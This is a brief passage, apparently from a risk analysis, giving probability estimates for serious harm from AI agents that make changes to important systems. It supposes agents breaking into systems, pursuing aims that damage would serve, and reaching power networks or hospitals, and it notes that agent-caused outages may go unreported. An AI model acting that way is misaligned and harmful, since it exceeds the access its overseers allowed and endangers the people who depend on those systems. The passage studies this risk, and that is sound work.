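| Agents choose 30% of those changes | 49% |
| One break-in in 200 does serious harm | 68% |

How much freedom companies give agents to change important systems therefore matters a great deal, and companies largely control this. The share of break-ins that do serious harm matters even more, and we can't rule out a share of one in 200 from the cases known so far. That share could rise quickly if agents began to pursue aims that damage would help them achieve, or if they broke into power networks or hospitals instead of technology companies.

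The estimate also depends on what becomes public. After an outage, a company may say only that a change went wrong, without mentioning that an agent chose it. Such a failure could meet the higher threshold for harm and still not be counted.
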